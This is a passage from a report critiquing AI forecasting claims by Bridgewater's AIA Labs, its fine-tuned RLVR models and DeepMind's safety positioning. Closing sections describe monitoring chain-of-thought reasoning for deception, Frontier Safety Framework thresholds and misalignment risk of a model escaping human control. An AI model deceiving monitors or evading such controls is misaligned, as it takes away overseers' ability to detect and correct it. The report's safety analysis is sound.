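$$p_{\text{blend}} = w\,p_{\text{AIA}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{market}}, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

The researchers blended the AIA Forecaster's forecasts with the market price and found that the best weight on the forecasts, *w*, was 0.87. A weight close to 1 means the price adds little. The blend scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system's 0.075 alone (lower is better), and the researchers concluded that the market price added nothing to the forecasts.

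However, the system had already seen the price. In the report's comparison of search methods, the system scored 0.085 on these questions without the market price and 0.075 with it. The blend used the 0.075 version, so the result shows only that adding the price a second time doesn't help. Adding it the first time improved the score by 0.010, which contradicts the conclusion.

The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so comparing 0.0753 with 0.0740 is fair. The system's 0.021 lead over the market is a less fair comparison, because the system started from the market's own estimate. Without the price, it scored about 0.085, which was about 0.012 better than the market and about 0.011 worse than the superforecasters. The headline score of 0.1076 presumably includes the same advantage. Using the score without the price for the market questions would raise it to about 0.109, still just below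 the superforecasters' 0.1110.

According to Dominus, only 57 of the 90 market questions in the July 2024 round had resolved by August 2026, but Alur and colleagues had scored 76 of them the year before. At least 19 of those 76 probably had no final outcome to score against. The most likely substitute is a later market price. In that case, a forecaster who stayed close to the earlier price would do well on those questions whatever eventually happened.

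### The harder test against markets

On MarketLiquid, the market price was more accurate than the AIA Forecaster, scoring 0.1106 against 0.1258 (lower is better). The system probably didn't see the market prices this time, because its score would likely have been closer to theirs if it had.

The blend was more successful here, scoring 0.106, about 4% better than the market price alone. The best weights were 0.33 for the system and 0.67 for the market, so a market price of 70% and a system forecast of 40% would give a blend of about 60%. The 95% interval for the system's weight ran from 0.12 to 0.47, which excludes zero, so the system's forecasts seem to contain information that the price does not.

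The blend's result is the more useful one for a hedge fund. Anyone can look up a market price, so a forecast is valuable to an investor only for what it adds to that price. A system less accurate than the market can still be worth having if it makes different mistakes. But the blend's score doesn't account for trading costs, and a gain of 0.005 might not cover them.

Both MarketLiquid findings are less certain than 1,610 questions would suggest. The five questions from each market share one outcome, so a forecaster who is badly wrong 30 days before the end is often badly wrong at 60 days too. If the score gaps within a market have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,610 questions carry as much information as

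$$\frac{1610}{1 + (5-1)\times 0.5} \approx 537$$

separate ones. The published p-value for the market's lead, 0.057, would then be roughly 0.2. Even 0.057 misses the usual threshold of 0.05. By the standard that made the system "indistinguishable" from superforecasters, it was indistinguishable from the market as well, although Alur and colleagues accept that it did worse.

The shared outcomes also affect the results for the blend. To test it fairly, the team chose its weight using every question except one, scored the blend on that question, and repeated this for each question. But the data used to choose the weight still included the other four questions from the same market, which had the same answer. This probably made little difference to the score, since there was only one weight to choose. The shared outcomes also make the interval for the weight look narrower than it should.

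The choice of markets may have made the test unusually hard. A market on whether something would happen by December could resolve in April or May only if the event had already happened or become impossible. Similar markets where nothing had happened yet stayed open, so the test excluded them. This exclusion makes surprises more common than they normally are, which worsens the scores of forecasters that reasonably gave them low probabilities, including the market.

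### Foreknowledge bias

The superforecasters answered before the events and the AIA Forecaster answered afterwards, so any leak of later information helps only the AIA Forecaster. Leaks through its searches are a bigger worry than leaks through the training data of its model, o3, and are harder to control. The report gives the end of that training data as October 2023 in one place and May 2024 in another, but both dates come before the questions.

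Alur and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. An agent forecasting as if it were July 2024 might run a harmless-looking search for "Google stock price analysis" and get an article reporting that the shares passed $190 that December, even if it asked for nothing later than July. Date limits can fail because publishers update old pages and many pages display live data. One search with a July 2024 limit returned the fashion company Tapestry's share price from a year later. Another, about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi, returned a current Wikipedia article with his rating from December 2024.

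Leaked information can make a forecaster look much more accurate than it is. When Alur and colleagues tested OpenAI's open-weight model OSS-120b on MarketLiquid, it scored 0.1076 and appeared to beat the market. They dismissed the result as "a mirage" because about 17% of the model's news queries had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions.

They estimated the leak rate for their own system in four steps:

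1. An LLM acting as a judge read 4,411 search results and flagged 236 of them (5.35%) as possible leaks.
2. The team checked 502 search traces by hand. The judge had flagged 81 of these, and 16 were real leaks. It had missed 9 leaks among the other 421.
3. In this sample, about 20% of the flags were correct (16 of 81), and the judge caught 64% of the leaks (16 of 25).
4. If 20% of the 236 flags were correct, the judge found about 47 real leaks. If these were 64% of the total, there were about 73 leaks, or 1.65% of all results.

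The figure from the last step is probably too low. Flagged results made up 16% of the hand-checked sample but only 5.35% of the full set, which makes the judge look better at catching leaks than it was. A safer method estimates leaks separately for flagged and unflagged results. In the sample, 9 of 421 unflagged results were leaks. At that rate, the 4,175 unflagged results in the full set would contain about 89 leaks, whereas the report's method implies 26. Adding the 47 leaks that the judge caught gives 136, or about 3.1% of results.

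Two robustness checks measured how much the leaks mattered. Both left out the supervisor and the Platt scaling, so the starting score was 0.1159.

| Check | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.1159 |
| Remove every response that the judge flagged | 0.1161 |
| Assume a forecast of 0.5 on every question with five or more flags | 0.1166 |

The changes are small even compared with the system's 0.0034 lead over the superforecasters. The checks are strict in that the team discarded the flagged responses even though about 80% of them were harmless. But by the estimate above, the judge missed about two-thirds of the leaks, and the checks don't remove those.

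Leaving out the supervisor may matter too. A leak that reaches one agent in ten barely changes the mean forecast, but a supervisor that reads the leaked fact in that agent's reasoning could become confident and override the other nine. The system would lose its whole lead if leaks had revealed the right answer to about 15 of the 498 questions. The checks make a large bias unlikely, but they can't rule out one of that size.

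### The live test

Forecasting events that haven't happened yet removes the problem. For its live test, the team drew 250 questions at random from about 1,500 open markets each night from 15 to 21 August 2025. On the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1002 without seeing the prices, slightly better than the market's 0.1111.

The result is encouraging, but as Alur and colleagues acknowledge, 64 markets are too few to show which of the two is more accurate. If the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across markets, its average over 64 markets has a standard error of 0.2/√64, or 0.025, more than twice the observed gap of 0.011. A gap of that size would reach two standard errors only with about 1,350 markets. No superforecasters took part, and all 64 markets closed within eleven days of the first forecasts, so the result doesn't measure longer-range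 accuracy.

The team also tested the system on markets that were still open, treating the current price as the right answer. On 1,750 of these questions, the system scored 0.0522 with search and 0.0910 without it. A score of 0.0522 means its forecasts typically differed from the price by about 23 percentage points. Alur and colleagues took the improvement as a sign that search makes forecasts better, which is reasonable because prices are usually informative. But the result is weak evidence of whether the system can beat the market, since a forecaster that copied every price would get a perfect score.

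### AI forecasting in late 2026

When AIA Labs published its report, superforecasters were still well ahead of LLMs on the ForecastBench leaderboard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best LLM a score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, and projected that LLMs would catch up in late 2026. This doesn't contradict AIA Labs' result, because the institute tested models without news searches or averaged runs, and it adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions, which puts its figures on a different scale.

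By July 2026, entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, where Sekhon was then working, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Cassi's system was the top AI entry, with a p-value of 0.41. Like the AIA Forecaster, it searches for recent news, combines forecasts from several models and has another LLM analyse their reasoning before it gives an answer.

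On 11 August, Cassi's system had a score of 76.6 on market questions, and the superforecasters had 75.6. The scores use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 0.5 scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The superforecasters' score was still based on their July 2024 forecasts, while the AI systems had answered newer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute warned that this comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

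Market prices help these systems too. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent price for each market question, and Dominus calculated that copying it would score 70.9 points. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, both less than copying would have scored. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price. None was significantly better after correcting for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

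Tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting website, compare people and AI systems more directly because both answer the same questions about future events. The organisers hide the humans' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. Ten of the site's best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, form one team, and the ten best bots form the other. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores below. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

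| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. Individual Pros did better than the team result suggests. In spring, nine of the ten beat every individual bot, and in summer four did. These samples are small (the spring comparison used 99 questions), but the change since 2025 is far too large to attribute to chance.

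People who follow the field have changed their minds accordingly. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) withdrew the view he had held a year earlier, that LLMs couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he isn't neutral. Alexander (2026) went further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing in November that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He thinks several challenges remain, including conditional forecasting, such as estimating how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Yuan and colleagues describe AIA Labs' work on the related problem of keeping forecasts consistent with one another.

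Good Judgment still disagrees, citing a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve interest rate decisions in which superforecasters beat the market and an AI system only matched it. The system's explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Rate decisions are a narrow subject, but one that macro funds care about.

None of this is an independent test of the AIA Forecaster. Bridgewater's system is not among the leading entries that the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus name, although ForecastBench also accepts anonymous entries. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) comes closest to an outside test. It compares its own agents with an "AIA-style reproduced baseline", but this is a reconstruction that presumably lacks Bridgewater's private news collection. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research from May, describes every claim of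 superforecaster parity that relied on past events as untrustworthy. It says the AIA Forecaster report made the best case of them and encourages live tests of such systems.

Bridgewater has since qualified its claim, and its research page now says the AIA Forecaster performed comparably to superforecasters "at the time of launch." That wording fits the evidence from 2025 and allows that newer systems may have overtaken it. The same page still calls it the first publicly documented AI system to "verifiably match" expert forecasters at scale. "Verifiably" is the hardest word to defend, because outsiders can check the published arithmetic but can't rerun the system, which depends on unnamed search services and a private collection of news.

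## The specialised models AIA Labs trained in 2026

AIA Labs released five pieces of technical research between June and November 2026, after Sekhon had given up his operating role. It had also presented a research tool for its investors in May. In its summaries, the lab repeatedly claims that a model trained for a narrow task on expert-checked data can beat leading general models, in Bridgewater's words, "at a fraction of the cost".

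None of the five papers names Sekhon as an author. Two date from March 2026, the month DeepMind announced his appointment, so he may have discussed them while he was chief scientist. Yuxuan Zhu of the University of Illinois is the first author of three of the papers, including the two from March. AIA Labs sponsored all three, and Daniel Kang, who works at both the university and the lab, co-wrote them.

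| Subject | Released or listed by the lab | Model trained | General model used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering financial documents | June | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.5 |
| Guarantees for trained models | July | Qwen3.5-4B | None |
| Wrong answers in training data | August | Six models | None |
| Database queries | August | Kimi-K2.6 | GPT-5.2 |
| Consistent forecasts | November | Qwen3.6-35B | GPT-5.1 |

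The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. Only the 4-billion and 35-billion models are small by current standards, and Kimi-K2.6 is one of the largest models anyone can download. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so the claim is easier to test on price than on size.

All five projects used fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower task. The model's earlier training already covered English and a good deal of finance, so fine-tuning needs far fewer examples than training a new model would. Most of the projects used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters (16 million in all), a typical add-on has two tables of 4,000 by 32, or 256,000 parameters in total.

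### Forecasts that contradict each other

Systems like the AIA Forecaster answer each question separately, so their answers can contradict each other. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 0.40, and the chance of winning by at least 5% at 0.50. A candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. At least one of the forecasts is wrong, but you can't tell which from the two numbers alone.

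The paper deals with three kinds of constraint:

- **Complements.** The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1.
- **Partitions.** If exactly one of several events must happen, such as a win for one of four candidates, their probabilities must add up to 1.
- **Nesting.** If one event implies another, it can't be more likely than the other. The election example breaks this rule.

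For each original question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes related questions that fit these constraints, making a cluster of about seven. GPT-5.1 then searches the web and forecasts each question separately, giving its reasons. The fine-tuned Qwen model then reads the whole cluster, including GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasons, and revises every forecast.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

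$$L = 0.33\,L_{\text{Brier}} + 0.33\,L_{\text{consistency}} + 0.34\,L_{\text{proximity}}$$

The first is the Brier score on the original questions. The second measures how far the forecasts break the constraints. For complements and partitions, it is the squared gap between the sum of the probabilities and 1. For nesting, it is the amount by which the narrower event's probability exceeds the broader event's (0.10 in the election example), multiplied by five. The third is the squared distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts, which discourages the model from reaching consistency through arbitrary changes.

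The team tested the method on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, all newer than the Qwen model. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.1517 to 0.1375, and the three measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%. The table compares the method with other methods and with versions of it that lack one component. Negative numbers are improvements on GPT-5.1's single forecasts.

| Method | Brier score | Complement and partition errors | Nesting errors |
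|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Plain average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| GPT-5.1 in place of the fine-tuned model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Smallest change that gives consistency | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| No reasons, only probabilities | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |

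Simply forcing the forecasts to be consistent gained only 2.8%. This method, called projection, moves them the shortest distance that satisfies the constraints, so both election forecasts become 0.45. If the true probabilities were 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they were 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was already right and projection makes it worse. The total squared error still falls in the second case, from 0.040 to 0.025, because the true probabilities are consistent and projection always moves inconsistent forecasts, taken together, closer to them. But projection gives the same result in both cases, so it can't correct the error that remains. It also leaves forecasts unchanged if they are consistent with one another but all wrong.

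Without GPT-5.1's reasons, the fine-tuned model had the same problem. It could detect that 0.40 and 0.50 conflicted, but not whether one of them was based on an outdated poll. Its gain fell to 2.7%, almost exactly the same as projection's.

Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from a trained model rereading the reasons given for the forecasts. In the table, the method was just as accurate without the consistency penalty, and nearly as accurate when the model read ten forecasts of a single question. The related questions and the penalty seem mainly to remove contradictions, which is useful to an investor whose decision depends on several forecasts at once.

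The evidence here that the fine-tuned model is more accurate than a larger one is weak. Its leads over GPT-5.1 in the same reviewing role (p = 0.17) and over a plain average of ten forecasts (p = 0.21) could both be luck. It was clearly more consistent than either.

The method also doesn't replace the larger model, since it needs about seven GPT-5.1 forecasts for every original question. Yuan and colleagues don't give a price, but they write that cost and running time kept them from applying it to large sets of questions. GPT-5.1 was also several versions old by November 2026, and the paper includes no test of whether newer models give more consistent forecasts.

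### Learning from answers a computer can check

The other four projects used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model attempts a task many times, and a program rewards the attempts whose answers pass an automatic check, such as matching the answer key to a maths problem. This method doesn't require people to write out the reasoning for the model to copy.

A common version, GRPO, compares attempts at the same question. Each attempt *i* gets a score called its advantage:

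$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

*R* is the reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four of 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right attempts have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the right ones. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. If the answer key is wrong, the model learns to make the same mistake.

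### Choosing what investors should read

In June, AIA Labs described a model that sorts documents for investors. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* lists Sarah Su, Kevin Zhu, Emily Xiao, Rohan Alur and Kang as its authors. Thinking Machines is the AI company of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The team used the company's training service, Tinker.

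The model performs six tasks. It judges whether a news article matters to a senior investor. For example, an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland counted as irrelevant, while one about his threat of new tariffs on China counted as relevant. The model also judges whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates and whether a research document helps to answer a given question. It separates new analysis from repeated text in research documents, and finds where the boilerplate begins in documents and in emails.

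General models were right about half the time when the prompt only stated the task. Instructions written by Bridgewater's experts raised their accuracy to the mid-70s. The best general model, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as GPT-5.5, reached 78.2%. The fine-tuned Qwen3-235B reached 84.7%, making 29.8% fewer mistakes, and cost 13.8 times less per task.

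The team first bought labels from non-experts, but many were wrong. To save the experts' time, it trained a model on those labels and tested the model on the same documents. Experts reviewed only the cases where the model and the label disagreed. This method finds isolated mistakes, but it can miss a mistake that the labellers made regularly, because the model learns to make it too.

Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the firm's own version of the report, credits the result to "proprietary investor-taste labels". The published tests don't isolate the labels' effect, but they do show how much the training method mattered. The Qwen model scored 44.8% before training and 73.5% with basic GRPO, still below GPT-5.5. The three main changes in the final method were alternating batches from different tasks, using a different formula to update the model, and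 keeping the model close to its best earlier version. Removing any one of these left the score between 72% and 75%, so expert labels alone were not enough to beat GPT-5.5.

The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the comparison was not independent and that both companies had an interest in the result. The report also omits the number of test documents and how often two Bridgewater investors agree. If they agree only 85% of the time, the model is already as good as the test can measure.

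It is unknown whether a newer general model has since passed 84.7%. *Frontier Financial Judgement* (Harris, 2026) offers some outside evidence from a similar task, in which AI agents pick out new information that could change a company's valuation. The best agent matched all of the equity analysts' labels in only 52.4% of cases. False alarm rates ranged from about 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to about 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Bridgewater reported that newer models were barely better at its tasks, but its example compared only GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4.

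### When the answer key is wrong

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) gives the best reason for paying experts to check data. Earlier researchers had reported that RLVR works almost as well with wrong answers as with right ones. Shao and colleagues trained a model on maths problems whose answers were supposedly all wrong, and it came within 5% of one trained on correct answers.

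Many of the supposedly wrong answers were correct, because some problems had several valid solutions and some answers were in a format that the checking program didn't recognise. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro, a checking program and manual inspection to remove the correct answers, which made up 16.4% of the data. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower on three groups of maths tests than the same model trained on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

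The wrong answers came from the model itself, so it could easily reproduce them and earned 149% more reward during training than it did with correct answers. Using random numbers as answers did much more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before training.

"Destructive" is a strong word for the milder cases, since scores fell by about 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong. When half were wrong, none of five improved training algorithms made up for the bad labels, and they scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data.

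Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of real human errors, using 600 examples from BIRD, a public collection of questions about databases. They found and corrected errors in 372 of them (62%). Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. The paper doesn't compare the trained models with leading commercial ones or give a cost. It covers only maths and database queries, where an answer is usually right or wrong. The effect could be different for investors' judgements, where experts may disagree.

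### Turning questions into database queries

Companies keep much of their data in databases that people search with a language called SQL. A text-to-SQL model turns a question in plain English into an SQL query. Zhu and Choi (2026) wrote *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* with Tengjun Jin and Kang. They extended the corrections to about 2,500 BIRD examples and found errors in 61% of the ones they examined. One question was about tweets with more than 1,000 likes, but the official query searched for those with more than 10.

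At least two experts checked each example, with help from an AI reviewer. About 91% of the errors the reviewer flagged were real, but it found only about a quarter of all errors. The document-filtering project may therefore have missed labelling errors, because its experts saw only the labels that a model disagreed with.

The automatic reward accepted any query that returned the right result on the sample database, but about a third of the accepted queries were not equivalent to the correct one. In one case the correct query averaged a customer's order totals, while the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched only because each of that customer's orders contained a single item. The team added a program that compares the logic of two queries, and cut the reward from 1 to 0.8 when the program found a difference. The team also penalised the model for skipping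 a required check against the definitions that came with a question.

The table shows the effect of each step on the percentage of questions Kimi-K2.6 answered correctly. The first three rows are calculated from the published differences. One test set of 498 questions keeps the original wording faults, and the other corrects them.

| Training | Faulty wording kept | Wording corrected |
|---|---|---|
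| None | 81 | 85 |
| Original BIRD examples, improved reward | 74 | 80 |
| Corrected examples, ordinary reward | 89 | 90 |
| Corrected examples, improved reward | 91.4 | 93.8 |

Training on the original dataset, which was 3.8 times as large as the expert-checked one, made the model worse than it was without training. This is the lab's strongest evidence for using expert-checked data.

The paper compares these scores with a human score of 92.96%. The model scored 93.0% on the faulty wording when it answered each question 16 times and chose the most common result. That is roughly equal to the human score, with a margin of error of about two points either way on 498 questions. However, the human score comes from BIRD's own test set, not from these questions.

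The main rival was OpenSearch, a system that guides GPT-5.2 through several stages. It scored 82.9% and 88.2% on the two sets, at $0.056 per question. GPT-5.2 on its own scored at least 12.7 points lower than the trained model when both had the same number of attempts. Part of that lead came from the starting model, Kimi-K2.6, which did fairly well before this training.

A single answer from the trained model cost about $0.035, 37% less than one from OpenSearch. "A fraction of the cost" overstates the saving, because the price was still nearly two-thirds of OpenSearch's. The saving doesn't apply to the 93.0% result, which took 16 answers. At $0.035 each, those would cost about $0.56, ten times as much as one OpenSearch answer.

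A fine-tuned Qwen3-235B fits the claim about price better. It cost $0.0077 per question, about a seventh of OpenSearch's price, and scored 87.3% and 88.8%. It led OpenSearch by 4.4 points on the faulty wording but only 0.6 on the corrected wording. Human-level accuracy on BIRD did not carry over to 135 harder questions from another benchmark, Spider2, where the model scored 37%, three questions more than the best rival system.

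Newer general models have appeared since. According to TokenFeed's *Google's SQL model now understands your data better than your DBA*, Google's Gemini-SQL2 leads the public BIRD ranking with 80%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 70.9%. These scores can't be compared with Zhu and Choi's 93%, because they used corrected test sets. Their paper doesn't include Gemini-SQL2 either, so it's unclear whether Google's model has overtaken theirs.

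### A guarantee for unseen questions

A fine-tuned model may do well on its training questions because it has memorised them. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) calculates a minimum accuracy on new questions that holds with 95% confidence. "Non-vacuous" means that the minimum is high enough to be informative, unlike a minimum below 0%, which any model would meet.

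Their main idea is that a model can't memorise much if training changed it only slightly. If the change fits into *C* bits of computer storage, the guarantee for answers scored as right or wrong is

$$\text{accuracy on new questions} \ge \text{training accuracy} - \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here *m* is the number of training questions, *n* is the number of answers per question used to measure accuracy, and δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. In a hypothetical example with a change of 7,000 bits (less than a kilobyte), 450,000 training questions and 64 answers per question, the penalty is about 8.3 percentage points. Measuring accuracy on a sample of 4,096 training questions, as the researchers did, adds about 2.2 points. A model that scores 70% in training should score at least 59.5% on new questions.

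An ordinary LoRA add-on is far too big for this. The authors made theirs 14,796 times more compressible on average, in three steps:

1. They trained a "teacher" version of Qwen3.5-4B with RLVR and an ordinary add-on.
2. They trained a "student" with a tiny add-on to imitate the teacher, which scored the student's own answers word by word.
3. They rounded each number in the student's add-on to one of five values.

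The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy in tests on maths, programming, general knowledge and text-to-SQL, with between 438,908 and 2.5 million examples each. The guaranteed minimum accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. The paper doesn't compare the student with a leading general model or give a cost, so it doesn't test the claim about beating larger models cheaply.

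The guarantee would be hard to use with the lab's expert-checked data. With 2,500 examples instead of 450,000, the penalty in the invented example would be about 111 points, which makes the guarantee worthless. A company can get a better guarantee by testing the model on questions kept out of training. The paper's formula for these questions has no penalty for the size of the change, and 500 of them, with 64 answers each, give a margin of about seven points. The result is more useful for explaining why RLVR can work on new questions than as a practical test.

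It also holds only if the new questions come from the same source as the training questions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is serious for an investor because markets keep changing.

### The Pocket Analyst

The Pocket Analyst Tool, or PAT, is an AI assistant for Bridgewater's own investors. Brendan McManus, Michael Ran and Santi Weight of AIA Labs presented it in May 2026. Bridgewater says PAT combines LLMs with the firm's written investment knowledge and software that does research in several steps, and that it uses investors' feedback to improve.

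The firm says PAT does hours of exploratory research in minutes. ZenML, a software company that summarised the presentation, wrote that such work would take an analyst "days or weeks". LLMQuant reported in *Bridgewater's 50-Year AI Moat* (August 2026) that hundreds of investment professionals were using PAT. None of these accounts gives a measure of its accuracy or cost.

PAT also complicates the lab's argument for specialised models. In its summary of the text-to-SQL paper, Bridgewater criticises the industry for "layering more scaffolding onto fixed models", meaning building software around a model instead of training it. PAT's multi-step software is such scaffolding, so the lab evidently finds both approaches useful.

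## The claim that DeepMind was best placed to build AGI safely

Sekhon wrote that DeepMind was the frontier lab best positioned to develop AGI safely, but the statement that CRN quoted contains no argument for this claim. DeepMind's researchers can publish such arguments on the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. It lists five essays by Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg and others, but none by Sekhon. The claim therefore has to be tested on evidence that he may not have had in mind.

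"Best positioned" could refer to the means to build AGI at all, such as money, computing power, researchers and independence from outside investors. It could also refer to how safely a lab works, including how carefully it tests and restrains what it builds, and a lab that leads in one can trail in the other.

In a hypothetical example, lab A has a 40% chance of building AGI first, and a 50% chance of making it safe if it does. Lab B's chances are 25% and 70%. Lab A is better positioned in one sense, because it is more likely to build AGI first and make it safe (20% against 17.5%), although lab B is more careful. But lab A is also far more likely to build it unsafely (20% against 7.5%). Someone who wanted to protect the public might reasonably join lab B because it is careful, or lab A to make it more careful.

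### Money, computing power and independence

DeepMind's resources were easy to document in March 2026. Alphabet's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was $114 billion, up 18% from a year earlier, and Google Cloud's revenue grew 48% to $17.7 billion. Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 was about 40% of annual revenue at that quarter's rate. OpenAI and Anthropic had to raise money from investors and rent much of their computing power from larger companies.

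Money can also improve safety. A lab that doesn't need to impress investors before its next funding round can afford to delay a release, or to pay for research that will never become a product. On 30 September, Google said it would temporarily withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). However, Anthropic, a much smaller company than Alphabet, had already restricted its Mythos model that year, so this kind of restraint doesn't require Alphabet's budget.

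Independence from outside investors also only partly frees DeepMind from commercial pressure. Alphabet has its own shareholders, and its search and cloud businesses compete with the other labs' products. Reuters linked Sekhon's hiring to Google's effort to catch up with those labs, and a company trying to catch up has a reason to release models quickly.

### The research record

DeepMind has worked on AI safety for longer than Anthropic has existed. In 2017, researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI published a paper that led to RLHF, the training on human ratings that most chatbots now go through. Legg co-wrote it with Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, so DeepMind shares part of its safety record with its rivals.

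More recently, DeepMind's Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argued in an essay for the institute that developers should keep AI reasoning readable. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and people or programs can monitor it for signs of deception. But one of the experts who graded the labs for the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, dismissed the chain of thought as an unreliable account produced after the fact. Shah and Dragan evidently don't take its readability for granted, since they want developers to work at preserving it.

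### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google's published procedure for deciding when a model has become dangerous enough to need special safeguards. Version 3.0, from September 2025, applied when Sekhon made his claim. Google replaced it on 17 April 2026 with version 3.1, which was still the latest version Google DeepMind listed in late July.

The procedure depends on thresholds called critical capability levels. Each describes a capability that could let a model contribute to severe harm if Google took no precautions. For each threshold, Google recommends a level of security for the model's weights (its parameters), because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards. The security levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. The table summarises the thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

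| Risk | A model reaches the critical level if it | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber attack | gives enough help with high-impact attacks to do the same | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
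| Faster AI research | has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| Automated AI research | can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

A new model goes through these steps:

1. Before releasing the model outside the company for the first time, Google runs "early warning evaluations", tests of dangerous abilities. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power to find out what a determined user could get from it. Later versions need a full assessment only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion.
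2. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. If a model crosses it, staff work out how close the model is to the critical level and prepare a response plan.
3. At the critical level, Google adds safeguards such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and checking users' identities. Testers then attack the safeguards to see whether they hold.
4. Staff write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
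5. An internal governance body has to accept the safety case before the model goes out. For the two AI research thresholds, this also applies to high-risk uses inside Google, such as automating AI research.

Gemini 3.1 Pro already crossed the alert threshold for cyber attacks but did not reach the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in an archive of company documents.

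A model reaches the threshold for faster AI research only after it has sped up progress, so any advance warning has to come from the alert threshold and from Google's records of how much its own work has accelerated. In October 2026, Google reported that AI had automated some parts of the research but had not significantly accelerated it end to end, according to the headings of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

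### What changed in April 2026

The change most relevant to Sekhon's claim concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treated this risk as exploratory, with misalignment thresholds "intended for illustration only" and no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. So in March 2026, Google's main safety document had no rule for deciding whether a model that might escape human control was safe enough to use.

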